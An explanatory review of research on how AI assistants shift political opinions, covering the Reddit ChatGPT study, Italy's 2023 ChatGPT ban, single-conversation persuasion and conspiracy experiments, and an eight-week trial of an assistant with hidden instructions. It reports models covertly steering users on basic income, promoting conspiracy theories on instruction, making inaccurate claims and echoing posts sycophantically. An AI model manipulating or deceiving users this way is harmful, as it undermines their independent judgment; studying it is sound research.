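The rent control poll is a panel study, in which the same people answer more than once. As in the study of Russian tweets, comparing each person's answers over time removes influences that stay constant but not those that change along with AI use. A woman of 24 might take a job in a large city, where her employer gives her ChatGPT and she rents a flat for the first time. If by July she uses AI every day and supports rent control, her answers would appear to show that AI changed her mind, even if renting did. A growing interest in politics could also lead someone both to ask an assistant more political questions and to adopt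 firmer views.

Researchers can group people by how much they used assistants at the start of the study, so that later changes in use don't affect who counts as a heavy user. They can also compare topics. Suppose a model's archived answers lean towards rent control but are neutral on nuclear power. If the model is influencing its heavy users, their views should drift on rent control but not on nuclear power. Drift on both would suggest that something else was changing their views. This check works best when the model's slant is unexpected. If the heavy users are mostly young graduates, and the model leans the way young graduates are already moving, their views would drift on the same topics with or without its influence.

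### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

An obvious way to look for an effect of AI assistants on opinion is to compare what people wrote before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, using almost 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They scored each comment by how closely its wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress in 2021. For example, Democrats used the phrase "gun violence" more often than Republicans, who more often said "gas prices".

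ChatGPT could have affected any group of Reddit users, so Wang and colleagues used the previous year as their comparison. They subtracted the change in scores after 30 November 2021 from the change after 30 November 2022, which removes anything that happens every winter. On a scale from −1 to +1, comments by liberal users moved about 0.003 further to the left, and comments by conservative users about 0.003 further to the right. The scores are so close together that, by the team's calculation, this shift would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile.

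The previous year is a weak substitute for an unexposed group because events specific to 2022 could also have changed opinions. The Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion in June, the midterm elections took place on 8 November, and Congress's January 6 committee referred Donald Trump for prosecution on 19 December. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared a year, six months or three weeks earlier, and found no polarisation on those dates. These placebo tests make the midterms and the abortion ruling less likely explanations, but they can't rule out the referral, which came after the launch, or any other event that winter.

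The week-by-week estimates show the change beginning immediately after the launch, before the referral. But this speed is also a reason to doubt that ChatGPT changed anyone's beliefs, because few people can have reconsidered their politics within days of trying a new chatbot. They could, however, have pasted its text into a comment the day they first used it.

Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction, saying that their results show a change in what people posted, not in what they believed. Their other findings fit this reading. The shift was about four times as large among people who rarely commented, whose comments also changed most in ways typical of ChatGPT, becoming longer and more predictable. Replies that looked machine-written leaned towards the view in the post they answered, as a sycophantic model's replies would.

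The evidence that particular replies came from a model is shaky. The team labelled comments as AI-assisted if they fell in the lowest 30% on a detector's estimate of the chance that a human wrote them. This relative cut-off labels the same share of comments however many people used ChatGPT. The detector also gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of having been written by a human, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. The main estimates of polarisation don't depend on these labels, but the explanation that models echoed the posts does.

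### Italy's month without ChatGPT

A ban gives researchers a comparison group that a worldwide launch doesn't. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, while people in neighbouring countries could use it throughout.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used the ban to study 88,022 software developers in Italy, France and Portugal. They counted each developer's weekly contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after it. They then applied a method called difference-in-differences:

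effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in France and Portugal

The change in France and Portugal is used to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. This accounts for anything that affected all three countries, such as a software bug that kept programmers busy across Europe. Bonabi and colleagues work with percentages, so they divide instead of subtracting. Suppose, with invented figures, that output rose by 2% in France and Portugal during the ban and fell by 4.5% in Italy. Without the ban, Italian output would presumably have reached 102% of its earlier level, but it reached only 95.5%. Dividing 95.5 by 102 gives 0.936, so the ban reduced output by 6.4%. The 6.4% matches their actual estimate, which has a 95% interval from about 2% to 10%.

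The method assumes that output in the three countries would have followed parallel trends without the ban. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. Bonabi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the weeks before the ban. This is only moderately reassuring, because in two of those weeks Italian output was 6 to 7% higher, relative to the other countries, than just before the ban, a difference as large as the effect they attribute to the ban.

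Two other analyses of the same ban reached different conclusions. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian developers who belonged to an organisation became about half as likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 developers and four working days on either side of the ban. The newer paper found no significant effect on overall output. It also found that less experienced developers produced more without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that novices produced 15.2% less.

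The analyses differ in how they define output and experience, which countries they compare and how many days they cover. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short for work that proceeds in cycles of design, coding and testing. This is a reasonable objection, but a longer period also gives other events more time to affect the results. Although code is fairly easy to count, researchers still disagreed about whether novices gained or lost. They would have even more choices in how to measure beliefs, so a study of beliefs should fix its questions and dates before anyone sees the results.

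### How circumvention dilutes an estimate

Some Italians got around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky report that Google searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban, then faded over the next three working days. They also estimate that the number of Italians using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

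An Italian developer who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN during the ban is still counted as having lost access. If a quarter of users got round the ban, the measured effect would be three-quarters of the effect on people who lost access. A measured fall of 6.4% would then imply a fall of about 8.5% among those people. The two effects are related in the same way as the intent-to-treat effect and the complier effect.

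The effect is diluted more across a whole population because many people never used the assistant. Suppose 20% of adults used it, a quarter of them got round the ban, and losing access changed the beliefs of the rest by 2 points. The average change across all adults would be 0.20 × 0.75 × 2, or 0.3 points. Dividing by 0.15, the share of adults who lost access, recovers the 2 points, but only for users who obeyed the ban. The most devoted users probably had the strongest reason to install a VPN, and the effect on them might have been larger.

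Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out circumvention by looking only at the first week, when they thought few people were using VPNs, and got similar results. The surge in searches on the first working day undermines that assumption. But circumvention would have made their estimate too small, so it can't explain why they found an effect.

Switching to another assistant would cause a similar problem. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) say that Claude and Google's Bard were still available to Italians during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was, and that Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, the ban left most Italians without a general-purpose assistant. A ban on ChatGPT today would send many users to Gemini or Claude, so a study of it would measure the effect of switching between assistants.

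### A ban study that measured beliefs

Neither team asked the Italian developers about their beliefs, and nobody appears to have published a study of beliefs during an AI ban or outage. In 2025, Luettgau and colleagues called field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes "extremely sparse".

A programmer who loses access to ChatGPT during a ban may work more slowly that afternoon, but someone who picked up a belief from ChatGPT in February will probably still hold it in April. A study of a four-week ban therefore measures only the effect of four weeks without new exposure. Outages of a few hours are almost useless for studying beliefs, except perhaps on election day, when people are looking up candidates they have never heard of.

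Studies of other restrictions suggest further difficulties. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe an experiment in which Chen and Yang (2019) gave randomly chosen internet users in China a way to bypass censorship. Access alone did not make them seek out more uncensored news. Their knowledge and political beliefs changed only when the researchers also encouraged them to read such news. Losing access to an assistant might likewise have little effect on the beliefs of people who never asked it about politics. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026), on Brazil's 2024 ban on X, found that users' responses depended strongly on their politics. If supporters of one party are more willing to bypass a ban, the people who lose access will lean towards the other party.

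A useful study would have to begin before anyone knew about the ban. Researchers could regularly survey a panel in several neighbouring countries, asking people which assistants they use, what they use them for, and what they believe about topics on which the assistants favour one side and topics on which they don't. After a ban, the researchers would compare former heavy users with non-users, in both the country with the ban and a neighbour. The invented figures below show changes in support for a policy that the assistant's answers favour.

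| Change during the ban | Country with the ban | Neighbouring country |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users before the ban | −1.0 points | +0.8 points |
| Non-users before the ban | +0.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Heavy users minus non-users | −1.5 points | +0.4 points |

The non-users' answers reflect each country's own news. In the neighbouring country, heavy users drifted towards the policy by 0.4 points relative to non-users. The estimated effect of the ban on heavy users is therefore −1.5 − 0.4, or −1.9 points. Researchers should keep people who got round the ban in the group they started in, and ask everyone about VPNs and other assistants to estimate how much their use dilutes the measured effect. They should also repeat the calculation for topics on which the assistant is neutral, where the result should be close to zero.

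### Staggered releases

Companies sometimes release an assistant in one country months before another, as happened with Bard and Claude in Europe. Like the gradual spread of Fox News across American towns, this leaves some people temporarily unexposed. But companies choose where to launch, and people in countries that have to wait can often use a rival. People also adopt an assistant gradually and by choice after it launches, so the problem that users differ from non-users remains. Bonabi and colleagues prefer to study a sudden loss of access because it affects all users at the same moment.

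Staggered releases can also mislead researchers if effects build up over time. Suppose an assistant is released in the United States in January and in Europe in July, and in each place it raises support for a policy by 1 point every six months. Between July and December, support rises by 1 point in both. A researcher who used the United States as the comparison group for Europe would wrongly conclude that the assistant had no effect. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing Europe only with places that don't have the assistant yet, but there are fewer of these after each launch.

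### When a product changes overnight

Studying an abrupt change to a product that people already use avoids some of these problems, because users chose the product before they could know about the change. The best example is *Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026), which examines what happened to Twitter users' opinions after Elon Musk bought the site in October 2022 and conservative content became more prominent. It uses a Pew Research Center panel with 8,362 respondents and 145 questions that Pew asked both before and after the purchase.

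People counted as Twitter users if they had visited the site daily in May 2021, well before Musk made his offer. After he bought the site, these people moved to the right, compared with everyone else, by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, or 1 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. They had not been moving to the right before the purchase. A separate panel of 2,171 people, asked different questions, showed a similar shift.

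The pattern across topics makes the result more convincing. Twitter users moved right on economic and social issues, especially race, but not on climate, where Musk is less conservative. A general swing to the right among the kind of people who use Twitter would probably have included climate. Serlin and Yorgason also allowed opinion on each question to follow a separate trend for every combination of gender, race, education, age and party. Daily Twitter users might still follow politics more closely than others of the same age and education, and so react differently to the events of those two years.

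The study also shows why researchers should measure use beforehand. Liberals were much more likely than conservatives to leave Twitter after the purchase. A survey of the remaining users would have found a more conservative group even if nobody had changed their mind.

Researchers could study a new version of an AI assistant in the same way. They would need a panel that had already recorded which assistant each person used, and an archive of answers showing which topics the new version treated differently. The change would also have to last. Grok's remarks about South Africa stopped within hours, while the changes at Twitter continued throughout the two-year study. Users of an assistant also see a new slant only if they ask about the topic, whereas Twitter shows political posts to people who came for something else. The effect of a model update could therefore be well below 0.04 SD, even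 if the slant in its answers were obvious.

### Running out of unexposed people

Most of these designs need people who don't use AI, and there are fewer of them each year. The share of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs has risen from 33% to 45%, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. As more people adopt it, the remaining non-users become less typical. If most of them are over 65, for example, comparing them with users can't show what 25-year-olds would have believed without AI.

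People who don't use AI assistants still see AI answers indirectly, mainly in search summaries. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% of voters said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates, more than four times the share who expected to ask a chatbot. Non-users also talk to people who use assistants and read articles that journalists wrote with AI help.

Comparing users with non-users understates the total effect of assistants because non-users are exposed indirectly, through search summaries and conversation. Suppose assistants move users' opinions by 3 points and non-users' opinions by 2. The comparison would show a difference of 1 point, but if half the population uses assistants, public opinion has shifted by 2.5 points. If indirect exposure moved non-users by the full 3 points, the comparison would show no effect.

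Once nearly everyone uses an assistant, researchers can still compare heavy users with light users, one assistant with another, or a model with its successor. People choose how much to use an assistant, so comparing heavy and light users has the same self-selection problem as the rent control poll. Comparisons between assistants or versions can reveal the effect of a slant that only some of them have, but a slant common to all of them would affect every group equally. To measure the effect of a common slant, researchers have to create a comparison group without it by controlling what some people's assistants tell them, as Velez and colleagues did for eight weeks.

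## Experiments with a single conversation

The simplest way to control what an assistant tells people is to put a chatbot in an online survey and choose at random what it will argue. Most of the evidence that AI can change minds comes from experiments like this, which can take each participant less than twenty minutes.

### How the experiment works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran a typical example with 903 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. It had four steps:

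1. Participants described a theory they found convincing and gave their reasons.
2. A language model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that argued against the theory, and others to a chatbot that discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.
4. Participants rated the same statement again.

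Some studies add a fifth step and ask the question again weeks later.

Average belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, among people whose chatbot argued against their theory. It fell by 1.4 points among people who had the unrelated conversation. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

14.6 − 1.4 = 13.2 points

The second group is needed because people could take part only if their first rating was at least 50. Some of them had probably given an unusually high answer that day and would have given a lower one the second time anyway. This is called regression to the mean, and the change in ratings after the unrelated conversation shows how much of it to subtract.

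Random assignment keeps the comparison fair only if people stay until the end. About 5% of those who argued with the chatbot left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of the other group. If the chatbot had annoyed the people who left, it would look more persuasive than it was. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis as if nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found an effect of 12.5 points.

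### Policies and candidates

The largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which side to argue, then compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across conditions, on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

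The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. However, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product of making so many.

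In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before national elections. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who supported the other side moved around 10 points. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that these effects are several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

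### Conspiracy theories

Research on conspiracy beliefs and chatbots began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced belief by about 20% on average among 2,190 believers. The result was surprising because many psychologists thought people held such beliefs to meet emotional or social needs, and that evidence would do little to change them.

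Later trials have confirmed that the effect exists. According to Velez and colleagues, a November 2026 review by the AI Trials Observatory found an average reduction of 0.45 SD across nine trials. The two original experiments found much larger reductions of 0.79 and 1.15 SD, but effects in standard deviations are hard to compare here. In *Just the Facts*, an effect of about 13 points came to 0.88 SD because the study excluded people with ratings below 50, which left initial ratings with an SD of only about 15. With an SD of 25, the same effect would be 0.52 SD.

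Among participants who first rated their theory above the midpoint of the scale, 23% of those who argued with the chatbot ended below it, compared with 1.5% of those who had the unrelated conversation. Most believers who argued with the chatbot therefore still thought their theory was more likely true than false.

The method also works, though less strongly, when a chatbot has little evidence to cite. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. They also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of the known facts did.

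### Arguing for the conspiracy

A chatbot can also make people more likely to believe a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned each person a model instructed to argue for or against it.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for | Change in belief when told to argue against |
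|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

None of these experiments had a control group that held an unrelated conversation, so the figures are changes from before to after. The gap between the two columns is still a sound estimate of how much the choice of side mattered, because people were randomly assigned to a side. In the first row, that gap is 25.7 points. If answering twice lowered everyone's rating by a point, the true effects in that row would be +14.6 and −11.1, but the gap would stay the same.

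On average, GPT-4o was not clearly more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. However, large changes in belief were more common when it argued against a theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

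A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually disobeyed the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points. This shows that companies can build models that resist such instructions. But if a company slanted its own model, users would have to resist the slant themselves, and participants did not do so reliably here. They rated the model that promoted theories as no more biased than the one that debunked them, and thought it made stronger arguments.

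### Summaries of history

The models in these studies were instructed to persuade, unlike most assistants. The experiment that Dolan reported, published in *PNAS Nexus*, is closer to a test of unintended influence. Its 1,912 participants read summaries of history that were either written by AI or taken from Wikipedia. The AI summaries were factually correct but still shifted readers' political opinions.

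A writer can sway readers without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to include. Two accurate summaries of a strike might begin differently, one with the workers' wages and the other with the patients who could not reach a hospital. The conspiracy experiments provide some evidence of how strong this effect can be. When standard GPT-4o had to promote a theory using only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points. In the conversations with the most accurate claims, the average rise was between 5 and 12 points, depending on the experiment.

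The history experiment used Wikipedia as its comparison, so it can't show which source was more neutral. A difference between the groups could come from a slant in either source. A third group that read nothing would show how far each source moved people's views, but not which account was fairer.

Reading a summary is a common way to use an assistant, since users ask for information or an explanation in most of their political messages. But participants in the history experiment read a text that someone else had chosen, whereas users can ask a follow-up question or look elsewhere. This may partly explain why the British comparison of chatbots with search engines found no detectable difference in opinions.

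### What the experiments estimate

In the persuasion experiments, nearly everyone assigned to a persuasive conversation has one, so the intent-to-treat effect and the complier effect are almost the same. In everyday use, the two can differ widely. Velez and colleagues describe such results as "conditional on a persuasive conversation taking place". This also applies to the openly persuasive conversation at the end of their own study, which moved opinion by 0.36 SD. The result of the history experiment is similarly conditional on people reading the summary.

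The experiments control the first two steps between a model's answer and a public belief by having the model argue for a position and showing the user the argument. They then measure whether the user accepts it and sometimes whether the user still accepts it later.

The estimates also apply only to certain people. In the example above, 903 of the 2,082 people who started the survey remained. The researchers excluded some for using a phone or failing a check, 296 for not describing a conspiracy theory, and 126 for giving theirs a rating below 50. The 13-point effect was measured in believers who were willing to write about their belief, so it would be a mistake to apply it to all adults.

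### Paid attention

Survey participants are paid, so they may read answers that an ordinary user would skim. Hackenburg and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their participants earned their fee after two exchanges with the chatbot but continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Still, these people had signed up for paid research, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone would keep up such demanding political discussions outside a survey.

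Persuading a user may not take a long conversation. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with an interval from 58 to 101%. Roughly halving the length of the chatbot's replies did not detectably weaken the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger advantage for conversation, which was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message had 66 to 71% of the conversation's effect. A single answer might therefore have most of the effect of a conversation, provided that the user reads it properly. These experiments don't show what happens when someone glances at an answer while doing something else.

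### Guessing the purpose

Participants who have spent ten minutes with a chatbot arguing against their belief can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Some may lower their rating of the belief to help the researchers, which psychologists call a demand effect.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from a version of the conspiracy experiment in which the chatbot still called the theory false and tried to persuade people, but was told not to use evidence or reasoning. The purpose was just as obvious, yet belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. If people were mainly trying to please the researchers, the two falls should have been similar. Up to about a third of the standard result could still come from politeness, regression to the mean or hearing that the theory is false. In another version, telling participants beforehand that the chatbot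 would try to change their minds did not increase the effect.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. With most models, arguing for a theory changed people's beliefs about as much as arguing against it, but had little effect on what they would post. The researchers reason that people who wanted to please them would have changed both their stated beliefs and what they said they would post.

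This argument is weaker than it looks, because promoting a conspiracy theory in public can be embarrassing and moving a slider is not. A participant who wanted to please the researchers might therefore move the slider but refuse to promote the theory. The pattern could even suggest that some of the increase in belief was shallow.

Asking people to donate their own money is a stricter test, because few would do so just to confirm a researcher's hypothesis. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including four world champions in debating. According to Tadepalli, the AI moved policy views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, and also got people to give more real money to charity. But persuading someone to give to charity is different from changing their politics, and a donation made a few minutes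 after a conversation doesn't show a lasting change.

### Warnings and trust

People who know that someone is trying to persuade them are often harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's political views by 48% (interval 37 to 60%). It made no detectable difference when the warning also told people which side the model would argue.

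Orchinik and Rand had no control group that had an unrelated conversation. Their models usually argued against a person's initial position, so regression to the mean would have looked like persuasion. The warning could not have reduced that part of the measured effect, so it may have removed more than half of the real persuasion.

In *Just the Facts*, telling people about the chatbot's aim did not detectably weaken the effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out the halving that Orchinik and Rand found. The estimated reduction was 1.8 points, with an interval extending to 6.1, and halving the standard effect would have meant a reduction of about 5.5. Orchinik and Rand also suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes.

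Distrust of AI in general gives less protection. In three experiments on conspiracy beliefs with a total of 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale added 2.1 points to the effect, but the beliefs of people with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. In an experiment in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), everyone talked to ChatGPT, but some people thought they were talking to a human expert or a layperson. The conversations reduced confidence in false beliefs whether the partner was labeled as ChatGPT, an expert or a layperson. Only the expert label made the conversations more persuasive, so people did not seem to be deferring to ChatGPT because it was a machine.

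Across the experiments in which models argued for or against conspiracy theories, frequent AI users changed their beliefs less in either direction. The difference between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was about 4 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in AI use. The people who use assistants most, and so have the most chances to encounter a slant, may therefore be less influenced by it than the average survey participant.

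### Weeks later

Most studies measure belief within minutes of the conversation, when the arguments are fresh. Follow-ups show that much of the effect disappears but some lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after a month and found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. At that rate, a 9-point effect would shrink to between 3 and 4 points. In the original conspiracy study, the reduction in belief was still present after two months.

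The experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings were a harder test, because they checked whether the conversation changed how people interpreted a later event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property. People who had earlier talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second incident. But the follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan (−0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, though the interval only just excluded zero.

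Researchers sometimes have too few returning participants to compare the groups precisely. Lin and colleagues used another method, which Costello and colleagues also applied to the Kirk experiment:

later belief = a + b × belief before + c × belief just after + error

If people who changed their minds more during the conversation still differ weeks later, c will be above zero. Because the method uses every participant's change, it can detect persistence that a comparison of groups would miss, but it doesn't give a causal effect. For example, if someone accidentally enters 90 instead of 60 at the start, then answers 60 both after the conversation and a month later, the equation would count the corrected typo as a lasting change of mind. Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids this problem, so the 36 to 42% is stronger evidence.

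### Opposing messages

In most of these experiments, participants don't hear the opposing case after talking to the chatbot. Outside the experiments, a voter who hears one side from an assistant may hear the other from a newspaper or a neighbour. Goel points out that experiments also leave out the hostility and misinformation that surround political arguments online, and that these may make persuasion harder.

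Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested the effect of an opposing message after a model without safeguards had promoted a conspiracy theory. They told participants that the model had misled them and had another chatbot rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. An ordinary opposing message would probably do less, because this correction came almost immediately and participants had just learned that the first chatbot had deceived them.

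Having heard counterarguments before does not seem to stop people from being persuaded. In *Just the Facts*, believers who had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as those who had heard few. The chatbot also reduced belief by 7.3 points among people whose friends and family were most likely to share the belief, although keeping their new view would have meant disagreeing with those friends and family.

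Follow-ups partly test this, since participants spend the intervening weeks among their usual news and acquaintances. The 36 to 42% of the effect that remained after a month therefore already reflects forgetting and any opposing messages. But many of the issues in that study were so obscure that participants may have heard nothing more about them, whereas they would keep hearing about the leading candidates in an election.

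## Experiments in everyday use

Someone who uses an assistant only to plan trips and tidy spreadsheets will never see a slant in its political answers. Single-conversation experiments can't show how common such people are. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week experiment in which participants chose their own topics. Some participants used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view on one policy whenever the chance arose.

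### Twelve weeks with one assistant

The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and image generation, so that people could use it in place of ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used an assistant could import its notes on their preferences. For about four weeks, the researchers paid participants to try the assistant on tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

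On 4 August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

| Group | People | Assistant for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view on basic income when the subject fitted | Impressions of autumn |
| Open | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive, about basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Impressions of autumn |

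A universal basic income is a regular government payment to everybody, with no conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm views, and because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and household money. An AI company might also care about it, since OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied such payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

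The assistant's hidden instruction was to bring up basic income briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted. The assistant raised doubts about the policy with supporters and made the case for it to opponents. People in every group earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

### A tenfold difference

At the end, participants answered three questions about a basic income, and the researchers combined their answers into one index. Positive numbers mean that participants moved towards the side the assistant argued for. The figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

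| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Imaginary vote on $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

For the last row, the researchers counted support for the payment as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against. The covert effect on the index is only just distinguishable from zero in a preregistered test for movement in the expected direction.

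They also asked one of the three questions in seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was distinguishable from zero. These surveys are weak evidence that covert persuasion doesn't build up, because five weeks in, only a third of the covert group had seen the assistant mention a basic income. If a mention had moved each of those people by 0.07 SD, the group's average would have moved by about 0.02 SD, which is too little for a weekly survey to detect.

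### How rarely the message arrived

The covert group's conversations show where the message was lost. These are averages per person over the eight weeks:

| What happened | Conversations per person |
|---|---|
| The person used the assistant | 65 |
| The person wrote something that could have led to a basic income | 18 |
| The assistant mentioned a basic income | 2.2 |
| The assistant argued the side it had instructions to argue | 1.2 |

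Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter at least one mention. When this didn't happen, they added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. They made these changes for all three groups, so the comparison stayed fair. The share of the covert group who had encountered a mention then rose from a third to 60% in three weeks. At the earlier pace, this would have taken 11 more weeks.

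The researchers conclude that ordinary use offers few opportunities for covert persuasion, which is probably true of most political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on their platform, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* ranked politics 66th out of 189 topics among American users of Claude.

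But the assistant also brought up a basic income in only about one in nine of the conversations that could have led to it. Mentions were therefore rare partly because its instructions were cautious. The researchers also had a second model remove some mentions that seemed forced. A company that cared less about subtlety could have reached more people, though more of them might have noticed.

The difference between supporters and opponents also suggests that delivery mattered. In the open conversation, people who supported a basic income moved further (0.42 SD) than people who opposed it (0.22 SD). Over the eight weeks, opponents moved further (0.057 SD) than supporters (0.022 SD). The two covert estimates are close enough for chance to explain this reversal. But arguments against a basic income were also harder for the assistant to work into the conversations, so supporters heard fewer of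 them, which is consistent with their smaller shift.

A trial on a different subject shows how much results can depend on whether researchers choose the topic. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those told to discuss personal matters, 43.1% of conversations involved emotional support, compared with 9.6% among those who could discuss anything. A study that used only the first group would have greatly overestimated how often people turn to ChatGPT for emotional support.

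### The effect on people who met the argument

The covert effect of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people whose assistant never argued about a basic income. To estimate the complier effect, the researchers needed to know how much the hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the argument. Among those who answered the final survey, it raised that share by 51 percentage points. The complier effect is then

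0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

Using unrounded figures, Velez and colleagues get 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If mentions too hedged to count as arguments also changed opinions, the effect would be spread across more people and smaller for each. The calculation also assumes that the instruction never prevented an argument the unmodified assistant would have made. This is fairly safe, because the unmodified assistant made such arguments to only about 1% of people.

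The message's rarity accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold difference. About half the group heard the argument, so if those people had moved by about 0.36 SD, as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 SD. The actual average was 0.034 SD, so rarity does not explain the remaining factor of about five.

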